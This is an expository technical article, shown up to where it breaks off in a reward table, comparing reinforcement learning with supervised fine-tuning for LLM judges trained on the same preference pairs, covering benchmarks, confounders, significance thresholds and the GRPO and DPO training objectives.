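# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for generative judges trained on the same preference data

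## What generative judges are and what a matched comparison must hold equal

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment of one or more answers to a prompt and ends with a verdict or a score. Developers use these judges to grade other models on benchmarks, pick the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward signal when training a new model. The two main ways to train a judge are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the judge learns to reproduce target text, which may be a bare verdict or a full written critique, often from a stronger model. In RL, the judge writes its own critiques and receives a reward whenever its verdict matches a known label. Both methods can use the same labelled data. Since 2025, several groups have trained judges both ways and have generally found the RL-trained judge more accurate. How much of that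 gap comes from RL depends on what else differed between the two judges.

### Preference pairs and judges

The shared data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. Usually, people read the prompt and answers and choose between them, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*. Developers can also create labels without human votes, for example by pairing a right answer with a wrong one for a mathematics problem with a known solution. For open-ended prompts, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, had a model distort the instruction, answered the distorted version, and treated that answer as the worse of the two. A judge counts as accurate when it agrees with the label, wherever the label came from.

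A scalar reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for each answer. It learns from preference pairs to give the chosen answer the higher number, and it produces no written explanation.

A generative judge keeps its ability to write text. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. Each training item has a prompt *x*, two answers *a* and *b*, and a label *l* that names one of them. The judge writes a text *j*, one token at a time, that includes its prediction of *l*. Training aims to make that prediction match *l* as often as possible. The prediction is the verdict, and it is the only part of *j* that can be checked against the label. The critique or reasoning that leads up to it is the rationale.

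One of their examples concerns a user who asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B introduces the disease and then explains seven. In condensed paraphrase, the judge's output runs as follows:

> The criteria are accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). Accuracy has the most weight because this is a medical question. Answer A explains nothing, and some of the symptoms it lists, such as vision loss, are not typical of the disease. Answer B is more accurate and explains each symptom, so the verdict is B.

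The verdict matches the label, so this output would receive the full reward in RL. The critique is more doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair sight.

Some judges compare two answers directly. Others score one answer at a time, for instance from 0 to 10, and a verdict on a pair then follows from comparing the two scores. Some judges may also declare a tie.

### The test sets

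Six test sets recur in this literature.

- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of hard chat, 740 on safety, and 1,431 on code and mathematics.
- *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), has 1,327 prompts, each with three good and three bad answers in different styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.
- *RMB*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), has 17,131 pairs across 49 kinds of request, with labels derived from GPT-4's scores.
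- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It has 16,038 human votes (PPE Preference) and about 12,700 pairs of one right and one wrong answer (PPE Correctness).
- *JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), has 350 pairs of one right and one subtly wrong answer, all written by GPT-4o, and a second set of 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
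- *PandaLM*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), has about 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three people as a win for one answer or a tie.

Accuracy means something different on each benchmark. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness labels show which answer is correct, while RMB labels show which answer GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human annotators on 75% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78% of sampled harmlessness pairs, so a judge that scores 85% on RMB agrees with GPT-4 more often than the annotators did.

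Scoring rules also differ. Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second, so Tan and colleagues run the judge twice on each JudgeBench pair, swapping the order the second time. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. For a judge that never declares ties, this measure is position-consistent accuracy. If such a judge picks a different answer after the swap, which is called a verdict flip, the pair counts as wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues follow the two-order rule on JudgeBench but show each pair only once, in random order, on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE. A judge that guessed independently at random for every verdict would score 50% on those three benchmarks and 25% on JudgeBench, while one that always chose the first answer would score about 50% on the three and zero on JudgeBench.

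RewardBench also leaves little room to distinguish between strong judges. The strongest model in Chen and colleagues' comparison already scores 95.1 on it, and when two judges both score above 90, even a large difference in skill can show up as only a point or two. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

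### Why sharing the preference pairs is not enough

Suppose one judge is trained by SFT on 20,000 preference pairs, another is trained by RL on the same pairs, and the RL judge scores four points higher. The choice of pairs cannot explain the gap, but many other factors can.

The starting checkpoint is the most obvious thing to hold equal. Chen and colleagues train some judges from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and others from a model already trained on about 800,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Comparing an SFT judge built on the first with an RL judge built on the second would credit RL with the effects of that earlier training. The prompt should also match, because it affects how the judge assesses answers. Chen and colleagues trained three judges by RL alone from the same 32-billion-parameter model, each with a different prompt. The first prompt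 gave no guidance on how to reason, the second included an instruction to produce grading criteria, and the third added an instruction to first classify the question as chat or reasoning. Average RewardBench accuracy was 89.5%, 90.1% and 90.8%, respectively. That 1.3-point spread is as large as some of the gains that papers attribute to training methods.

Judges also differ in whether the rationale precedes the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so only text before the verdict can influence it. PandaLM's own judge and JudgeLM, another early family, give the verdict first, so their explanations may help a reader but cannot affect the verdict. If an SFT judge answers at once and an RL judge reasons first, the comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of RL.

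Rationales from a teacher model also add information that the labels lack. A label on a pair carries at most one bit, while a rationale of several hundred words shows which criteria to apply, which facts to check and how to weigh them. To build their SFT data, Chen and colleagues first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rationales. About a quarter of these reached the wrong verdict, so the group gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty rationale with the correct label and had it write a new one. A judge trained on these rationales learns from two much stronger models as well as from the labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b writes the rationales and also supplies the labels used to evaluate every judge, so the imitating judge sees the reasoning that produced the correct answers. The extra information favours SFT when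 the RL judge had no teacher, and favours RL when the RL judge started from the teacher's rationales and its rival saw only labels.

Two judges may also train on very different numbers of pairs from the same collection. Chen and colleagues use about 8,700 pairs for SFT and 64,000 for RL, so comparing the finished judge with its SFT checkpoint measures the combined effect of RL and more than seven times as many labels. RL also tends to use more compute. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, one pass of SFT over the data took about 10 hours on 8 GPUs, and the reasoning judges needed two or three passes, or 160 to 240 GPU-hours. RL took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs and did best at 100 to 200 steps, or 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. More SFT might not have helped, since the group stopped where validation performance peaked, but comparing the methods at equal compute is still a different experiment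 from running each until it stops improving.

Researchers must also choose which checkpoint to report, since a training run produces many versions of the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues choose using a validation set drawn from the same source as the training data. Whitehouse and colleagues choose using RewardBench, which is also one of their reported test sets, so their RewardBench figures are slightly inflated. Choosing on a test set distorts a comparison most when it is done for only one of the two judges.

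The last item on the list can change a judge's score by several points. A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's text, and sometimes it finds none because the judge repeats itself, reaches its length limit or answers in the wrong form. Tan and colleagues found no usable verdict in 246 of 700 outputs from one version of the Prometheus 2 judge, and examples of unusable answers from their fine-tuned judges include "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". PandaLM's judge declared a tie 479 times out of 700 on a test set that contains no ties. Such outputs lower a judge's score regardless of how well it can tell which answer is better.

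RL often fixes this problem directly, since an unreadable verdict earns no reward or a penalty. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, 5 to 10% of outputs were malformed after SFT and under 1% after RL. In a hypothetical example, two judges might each be right in 80% of their readable verdicts, with 7% of the SFT judge's outputs unreadable and 0.5% of the RL judge's. If the scorer counts unreadable outputs as wrong, the judges score 74.4% and 79.6%. If it replaces them with coin tosses, they score 77.9% and 79.9%. The change in scoring shrinks the gap from about five points to two, although neither judge has become better at telling good answers from bad. The improvement in formatting is useful, but retrying each failed output once might achieve much of it without RL.

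### Five contrasts

Researchers compare different versions of SFT and RL. Some use answer-only SFT, in which the target text is only the verdict. Others use rationale SFT, in which the target is a rationale followed by the verdict. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the rationale. RL here means RL on verdict correctness, usually with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled output against others for the same input. An RL-only judge starts RL from an instruction-tuned model, without a supervised judging stage.

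Offline methods fall between SFT and RL and learn from a fixed set of outputs. In rejection sampling, the developer samples several rationales per pair, keeps those that end in the correct verdict, and fine-tunes the judge on them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the judge trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse output. Both methods use the label to sort rationales, as RL does, but in online RL the judge keeps producing new rationales as it changes.

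| Contrast | Question it answers | What tends to differ besides RL |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT against RL | Does a judge that reasons and earns rewards beat one that learns bare labels? | Reasoning before the verdict; length of output |
| Rationale SFT against RL, from the same base model | Is it better to imitate rationales or to earn rewards for verdicts? | Teacher's knowledge, on the SFT side |
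| Rationale SFT against the same model with RL added | What does RL add once a judge can already reason? | Extra pairs, extra compute, fewer malformed outputs |
| Offline training on verdict labels against online RL | Does it help to sample new rationales during training? | Compute; number of training rounds |
| RL-only against SFT then RL | Does the supervised stage still matter once RL follows? | Teacher's knowledge, on the SFT-then-RL side; sometimes the prompt |

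Comparing answer-only SFT with RL is the weakest test of RL because only the RL judge reasons. A large gap could appear even if RL adds nothing beyond what any training on rationales would add. Comparing offline training with online RL is the sharpest test, at least in principle, because both judges reason and learn from the same verdict labels. Adding RL to an existing SFT judge keeps the starting point fixed, but the comparison needs a control that uses the additional pairs in some other way. Chen and colleagues include a partial control in which they continue training the distilled judge with answer-only SFT on the full data. This matches the pairs, but it also trains the judge to stop reasoning.

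### How large a difference must be to count

Even a perfectly matched comparison has sampling error, because the test set is finite. If a judge's true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, this is √(0.25/350), or about 2.7 percentage points. At the same accuracy on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs, it is about 0.4 percentage points.

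If the two judges had been tested on separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times that of a single judge's score, or 3.8 points on JudgeBench. The scores would then have to differ by 1.96 times that, about 7.4 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

In practice both judges are tested on the same items, which reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question for this reason. Only items that exactly one judge gets right help show which judge is better. With *d* such items out of *n*, the standard error of the difference is close to √*d*/*n*, provided each judge wins roughly half of them. If two judges split this way on 70 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error falls from 3.8 points to 2.4,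 and the smallest statistically significant difference falls from 7.4 points to 4.7. One judge would then have to win at least 44 of the 70 pairs.

The table below shows the results of both calculations for each test set, for judges near 50% accuracy. The last column assumes that exactly one judge is right on 20% of the items.

| Test set | Pairs | Standard error of one score | Difference that counts, separate samples | Difference that counts, same items |
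|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| PandaLM | about 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| PPE Preference, without ties | about 10,200 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| RM-Bench | 11,943 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| PPE Correctness | about 12,700 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| RMB | 17,131 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Sampling error shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50%. Near 90%, where many judges now score on RewardBench, the threshold for separate samples is about 1.5 points instead of 2.5. A reader can't work out from two published accuracies how many items the judges disagreed on. Unless the study reports a paired test or releases its item-level results, the reader can compute only the threshold for separate samples, which is larger than the paired one, and can't tell whether a difference a little below it is real.

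For the larger test sets, these standard errors are too small because the pairs are not independent. PPE Correctness has five pairs for each of 2,555 prompts, and a judge that misunderstands a prompt may well fail all five. If a judge always got all five right or all five wrong, the set would be equivalent to only 2,555 independent items, and the standard error would be 1.0 point instead of 0.4. The true standard error is between these two values. For RM-Bench, which has nine comparisons per prompt, the range is 0.5 to 1.4. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that properly account for clustering can be more than three times as large as naive ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to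 60% too small.

Studies of judge training also make many comparisons at once. Four training recipes give six pairs of judges, and comparing each pair on five test sets gives thirty differences. Even if none of these were real, one or two would be expected to pass the 95% threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only after accounting for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint also overstates accuracy. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 90% on RewardBench and made independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high. Successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the real overstatement is smaller.

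These calculations don't account for the randomness of training. Two RL runs with the same recipe but different random seeds produce different judges, and testing both on a million pairs would measure the gap between them precisely, even though the recipe didn't cause it. Only repeated runs can show that one recipe is better than another. When a study trains each judge once, a difference that clears the thresholds above shows that one particular judge is better than another, but it is still an inference that the training method is better.

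## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do with the same preference pair

For the sickle-cell question from the previous section, answer A is a bare list, answer B is a fuller explanation, and the label is B. SFT and RL both use this pair to adjust the judge's parameters, but they train on different text and weight it differently. In the formulas below, *q* is the input (the prompt and both answers), *l* is the label, and π(text | *q*) is the probability that the judge writes that text given *q*.

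### Imitating a verdict or a rationale

In answer-only SFT, the target is the single token "B", and the loss is its negative log-likelihood:

> loss = −log π(*l* | *q*)

A judge that gives B a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29 on this pair, using natural logarithms. The loss approaches zero as the probability approaches one. The update trains only the choice between A and B.

Rationale SFT puts the tokens of a rationale, *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, before the verdict, and adds a loss term for each:

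> loss = −Σₜ log π(*z*ₜ | *q*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁) − log π(*l* | *q*, *z*)

Chen and colleagues write this loss as one sum over all the output's tokens. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a rationale part and a verdict part but weights the two equally, so the loss is the same. With a 500-token rationale and a one-token verdict, the verdict is one of the sum's 501 terms.

The verdict's share of the loss can be smaller than 1 in 501. Suppose the judge gives each of the 500 rationale tokens a probability of 0.7. Together they add about 178 to the loss. The verdict comes right after a statement that B is more accurate, so the judge may give "B" a probability of 0.99, which adds only 0.01. The judge makes its decision earlier, in the few words of the rationale that favour one answer, and the loss gives those words no extra weight. Writing "a long list" where the teacher wrote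 "eleven symptoms" can increase the loss as much as preferring the wrong answer.

### Where the rationales come from

A preference pair doesn't include a rationale, so the developer has to obtain one. One way is to show a teacher model the label and ask it to justify that choice, as Chen and colleagues did for the pairs their first teacher got wrong. This produces a rationale for every pair, even those with a wrong label. Because the label is in the teacher's prompt, the rationale may also not show how a judge could have reached the verdict without it.

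The other way is to hide the label from the teacher, sample several rationales, and keep those that reach the right verdict. Hong and colleagues do this with a reasoning model and keep the longest correct rationale for each pair because, they argue, longer ones contain more self-checking. Their judge learns the teacher's wordiness along with its reasoning, and they use RL partly to make the judge less wordy.

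Filtering by the label is a weak check when only two verdicts are possible. A teacher guessing at random would have a 99.6% chance of reaching the right verdict at least once in eight tries, and the rationale kept from that try would be worthless. Filtering also removes any pair on which the teacher always disagrees with the label. Some of those pairs are mislabeled, but others are the hard cases a judge could learn the most from.

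### Rewarding the verdict

RL has no target text, so the updates come from rewards instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, with a trained reward model as the source of the scores. For each input, the algorithm samples *G* outputs, gives output *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and computes an advantage that compares this reward with the rest of the group:

> *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

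Training then maximizes this quantity, averaged over preference pairs:

> *J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens in output *i*, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token *t* in that output under the current judge divided by its probability under the judge that sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling. The KL term penalizes the judge for drifting from a reference judge π₀, usually the checkpoint from just before RL.

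The formula simplifies if the developer makes only one update per batch of samples, as in DeepSeekMath's runs. Every ratio is then 1, so clipping has no effect. Apart from the KL term, the gradient is the SFT gradient on the judge's own outputs, with each output's gradient multiplied by its advantage and divided by its length.

Suppose the judge writes eight outputs about the sickle-cell pair, and six end in B, the right verdict. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The update makes the six correct outputs a little more likely and the two wrong ones much less likely.

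If a share *p* of the outputs is correct, each correct output has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each incorrect output has an advantage of −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves for finite groups. The table shows both advantages for groups of eight. Its last column gives the sum of the positive advantages, as a measure of how strongly the pair influences the judge's training.

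| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Hong and colleagues compute the standard deviation with *G* − 1 in the denominator instead of *G*, which changes the advantages in the six-of-eight example to +0.54 and −1.62.

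If all eight outputs are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The standard deviation is then zero, and implementations typically mask or skip the prompt, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). This happens more often as the judge improves, so much of the sampling late in training produces no update. A judge with a 75% chance of being right on each output gives eight identical verdicts on about 10% of pairs, and one with a 95% chance does so on about 66%.

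Some developers, including Chen and colleagues, use rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In the six-of-eight example, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages are still (1 − 0.5)/0.866 = +0.58 and (−1 − 0.5)/0.866 = −1.73. Replacing each reward *r* with *cr* + *d*, for any positive *c*, multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by *c*, and *d* cancels. Two GRPO judges that differ only in whether a wrong answer gets 0 or −1 therefore have the same training signal. The signal can differ if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or if the reward takes a third value, which rescaling 1 and 0 can't produce. For judges that also rate how strong the preference is, for example, Hong and colleagues give 0.5 for picking the right answer with the wrong strength.

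GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the earlier example, the judge's mistaken remark about vision loss gets the same +0.58 as the rest of the critique because the verdict was right. Training can make that mistake less likely only through other samples in which it leads to a wrong verdict.

Dividing by length adds another distortion. A wrong output of 250 tokens gets −0.0069 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.0017, so writing more reduces the per-token penalty for an error. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias. In its mathematics experiments, removing both the length and standard-deviation divisions made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. When a judge's rationales grow longer during GRPO, the algorithm may be part of the cause, and the extra length does not necessarily mean better reasoning.

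### Rejection sampling and DPO

Applied to the same eight outputs, rejection sampling fine-tunes the judge on the set *V* of six correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss:

> loss = −(1/|*V*|) Σ log π(*o* | *q*), summed over the outputs *o* in *V*

The judge learns from the label and from text it could have written itself, without a teacher. But it never learns directly that the other two rationales were bad. A pair with eight correct outputs stays in the training set, although GRPO would ignore it. Easy pairs can therefore dominate unless the developer limits how many samples each pair contributes.

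DPO uses the wrong outputs too. In the example, any of the six correct outputs can serve as the better output *o*⁺ and either of the two wrong ones as the worse output *o*⁻, which gives twelve combinations. The loss is

> loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*o*⁺ | *q*)/π₀(*o*⁺ | *q*)) − log(π(*o*⁻ | *q*)/π₀(*o*⁻ | *q*))])

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and π₀ is again the reference judge. At the start of training π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the judge comes to favour the better output over the worse one by more than the reference did. Only this gap matters, so the loss can fall even while both outputs become less likely.

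Both methods usually work from a fixed set of outputs, so the two wrong rationales show only the original judge's mistakes. Once the judge starts making different mistakes, the set has no examples of them. Rejection sampling can also run online, with new outputs from the current judge at each step. In DeepSeekMath's experiments on mathematics, the online version matched the offline one early in training and clearly beat it later, when the model's outputs had moved away from the original samples.

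### What the reward can and cannot teach

These formulas suggest ways RL could improve on rationale SFT. First, RL trains the judge on its own mistakes. In SFT, every target token follows text the teacher wrote, so a judge that tends to mistake length for thoroughness may never encounter that error in training. In RL, it writes the error, reaches the wrong verdict, and becomes less likely to write it again. Second, the verdict has more influence on training. It supplies only one of the 501 loss terms in the SFT example, but in GRPO it sets the sign and size of the update for all 501 tokens.

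RL could also concentrate on hard pairs, though how far it does so depends on the algorithm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that common methods all increase some function of *p*, the judge's probability of reaching the right verdict. REINFORCE increases *p* itself, online rejection sampling increases approximately log *p*, and GRPO increases approximately 2 arcsin √*p*. Answer-only SFT also increases log *p*, but for a judge that writes no rationale.

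The slope of each function with respect to the log-odds of a right verdict, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), shows how strongly a pair affects training under each method. As the table shows, the slope is *p*(1 − *p*) for REINFORCE, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for GRPO and 1 − *p* for log-likelihood.

| Probability of a right verdict | REINFORCE | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
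| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

GRPO pushes hardest on pairs where the judge is undecided. It pushes equally on a pair the judge nearly always gets right and one it nearly always gets wrong, while log-likelihood pushes much harder on the second. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats GRPO's emphasis on easy items as a flaw and proposes an RL algorithm whose objective approaches log *p* as the number of samples grows. The algorithm matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one function of *p* over another, since a flexible enough model with perfect optimization would reach *p* = 1 on every item under all of them.

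RL can't reward a rationale that the judge never writes. Mroueh's analysis shows this for an idealized version of GRPO, in which each round finds the exact optimum and the KL penalty ties the judge to its starting checkpoint. On any one pair, a round multiplies the starting probability of every correct output by one factor and that of every wrong output by a smaller one. With a starting accuracy of 0.75 and a KL weight β of 1, one round raises accuracy to about 0.97. An output that starts at zero probability stays there, and a sound rationale gains nothing over a flawed one that reaches the same verdict by luck. A real judge uses the same weights for every pair, so training can still favor habits that lead to right verdicts on many pairs over habits that succeed only by luck.

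Similarly, Davis and Recht point out that a model can't make progress in mathematics if it never samples a correct answer. Judges rarely get stuck in this way, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. But a judge that has no information about whether sickle-cell disease affects the eyes is still rewarded when it guesses correctly, and the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Over many pairs, most of this noise cancels out, but the judge still learns any cue that predicts the labels, including shallow ones such as length. A teacher's rationale, by contrast, can include the missing fact.

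Some of RL's apparent gains may come from restoring ability that SFT had damaged. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained two models on an arithmetic card game and tested them under changed rules. One model's accuracy under the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. The other went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%. Neither exceeded its earlier peak. The study covers one narrow task, but its results are a reason to compare an RL judge with the best SFT checkpoint as well as the last.

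RL can't correct wrong labels either. Suppose the sickle-cell pair were mislabelled A. Of the same eight outputs, the two that favoured A would now count as right and get +1.73 each, while the six that favoured B would count as wrong and get −0.58 each. The fewer outputs that reach the mistaken verdict, the more strongly GRPO reinforces each one. If none reach it, the pair provides no training signal.

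Random labelling errors do less damage than this example suggests. If a fraction η of labels is wrong at random, the average GRPO update shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η but keeps its direction, because GRPO's push is equally strong at *p* and 1 − *p*. With 20% of labels wrong, the average update is 60% of its original size. Under log-likelihood, the pushes from correct and incorrect labels balance when the judge picks the better answer with probability 1 − η, so with the same error rate SFT trains the judge to pick it only 80% of the time. Systematic errors are worse for both methods. If annotators reliably favour the longer answer, both train the judge to do the same.

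The problem has to be fixed in the data. To train a model that checks mathematical reasoning, *OPV* (2025) removes trivial cases and cases that are ambiguous even to experts before starting RL.

### Why online training should beat maximum likelihood at all

RL samples new rationales, but every reward in the example still comes from the same label B that SFT uses, so it isn't obvious why online RL should produce a better judge than maximum likelihood on the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for models that write answers. The offline method in the paper is DPO on human preference pairs. The online method trains a reward model on those pairs, then has the language model write new answers and learn from the reward model's scores.

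The two methods provably give the same result under certain assumptions. A language model can itself serve as a reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its score. Suppose the reward models considered are exactly those that language models define in this way. Fitting a reward model to the preference pairs is then the same maximum-likelihood problem as fitting the language model directly. The RL stage maximizes reward plus entropy, and its solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If the reward is log π, where π is the directly fitted language model, that solution is π itself, so RL produces the same model as direct fitting.

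The proof assumes that both stages reach their exact optimum and that the chance of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The version that covers DPO, which includes a reference model, also assumes that the best solutions lie within the set of models considered. Swamy and colleagues add that a similar argument applies to RL with a reward model learned from right-or-wrong labels.

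Their experiments contradict the theorem's prediction. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data, optimizer and hyperparameters for both methods. For the online method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and ran DPO on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across the amounts of preference data they tested.

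At least one assumption must therefore fail in practice, and the group tested several explanations. Better regularization toward the starting model can't account for the whole gap, because both methods used the same regularizer. The larger number of samples doesn't seem to make optimization easier either, since nearly tripling the prompts barely changed the win rate. Reward models generalized better than DPO models to new text, but they were also better on held-out pairs from the training distribution, which also needs explaining.

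They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one, and that a simple reward model can be learned from less data. RL then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all of them. If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. When they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as checking, the online gain fell to about 1%. When they scored summaries by word overlap with a human reference, so that a good reward model would have to memorize the references, the gain disappeared. These tests support the explanation, but both also changed the task in other ways, and they call it the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

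It is unclear how far this explanation applies to judges. In RL on verdict correctness, a program compares the verdict with the label directly, so no simple learned reward model narrows the search. With either training method, the judge has to learn the hard part, which is applying the right criteria to unfamiliar answers. The two-word experiment still suggests that online training should help little if a judge outputs only a one-token verdict, and could help more if it writes hundreds of tokens first.

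Other work suggests that the choice of loss matters less than whether the training text comes from a recent version of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on mathematics and instruction following. Online DPO, GRPO and a version of DPO that refreshed its samples only periodically performed about equally well, and all three strongly outperformed offline training.

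Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, separate the two factors more directly. They saved every output from an RL run, then fine-tuned the original model on those outputs in order with the plain SFT loss. They used no rewards and kept the wrong answers. Throughout training, the new model stayed within about one percentage point of the RL model, on average, on four reasoning benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, where RL had improved on the base model by about 72 points, repeated SFT on only the last of 1,000 batches came within 0.9 points of the RL model.

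Replaying the RL updates themselves on the saved outputs reduced accuracy on one mathematics benchmark nearly to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute this drop to the mean reward that RL algorithms subtract. The subtraction doesn't change the average update when a model trains on its own current samples, but on another model's samples it pushes the new model away from the one that wrote them, and small differences grow. Offline training on wrong outputs therefore needs a safeguard, such as DPO's comparison with a reference model.

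*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that offline training is a strong alternative for reasoning models, partly because one set of samples can serve many training runs. Theory also gives some support to sampling less often. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses among *K* actions and refreshes its samples only every *S* updates. The model reaches the best action for any fixed *S*, provided the refreshes never stop. If the best action starts with a small probability *x*, refreshing at every step can take on the order of *x*^−(*K*−1) updates, while a well-chosen delay takes on the order of (1/*x*) log(1/*x*). With four actions and *x* = 0.1, these come to 1,000 and 23 updates, ignoring constants. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a separate parameter for each action, conditions far from those of a language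 model, and it doesn't cover training on a fixed set of samples.

Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that RL helps mostly by finding better text to train on, and that a model can then learn from that text with the SFT loss. If the same holds for judges, SFT on the rationales from the last steps of an RL run should make a new judge nearly as accurate as the RL judge.

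## Separating the gain from reasoning first and the gain from reinforcement learning

When an RL judge that reasons before its verdict beats an SFT judge that answers without reasoning first, the cause could be the reasoning, the RL or both.

### JudgeLRM: one training set, two methods

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, once by SFT and once by RL. (Chen, Li and colleagues, who built RM-R1, are a different group.) Both methods used the dataset from *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), which was collected for an earlier family of judges. Each of its 100,000 training items contains a question, two answers, GPT-4's score for each answer, and GPT-4's explanation. Another 5,000 items serve as a test set.

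The RL judges had no supervised judging stage. Their prompt told them to reason step by step and then score each answer from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. GRPO then trained them for one pass over the data, with a reward that adds up four terms:

| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Reasoning and scores correctly marked | +1 |
| | A score outside 1–10 | −0.5 |
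| | Severe formatting errors | −1 |
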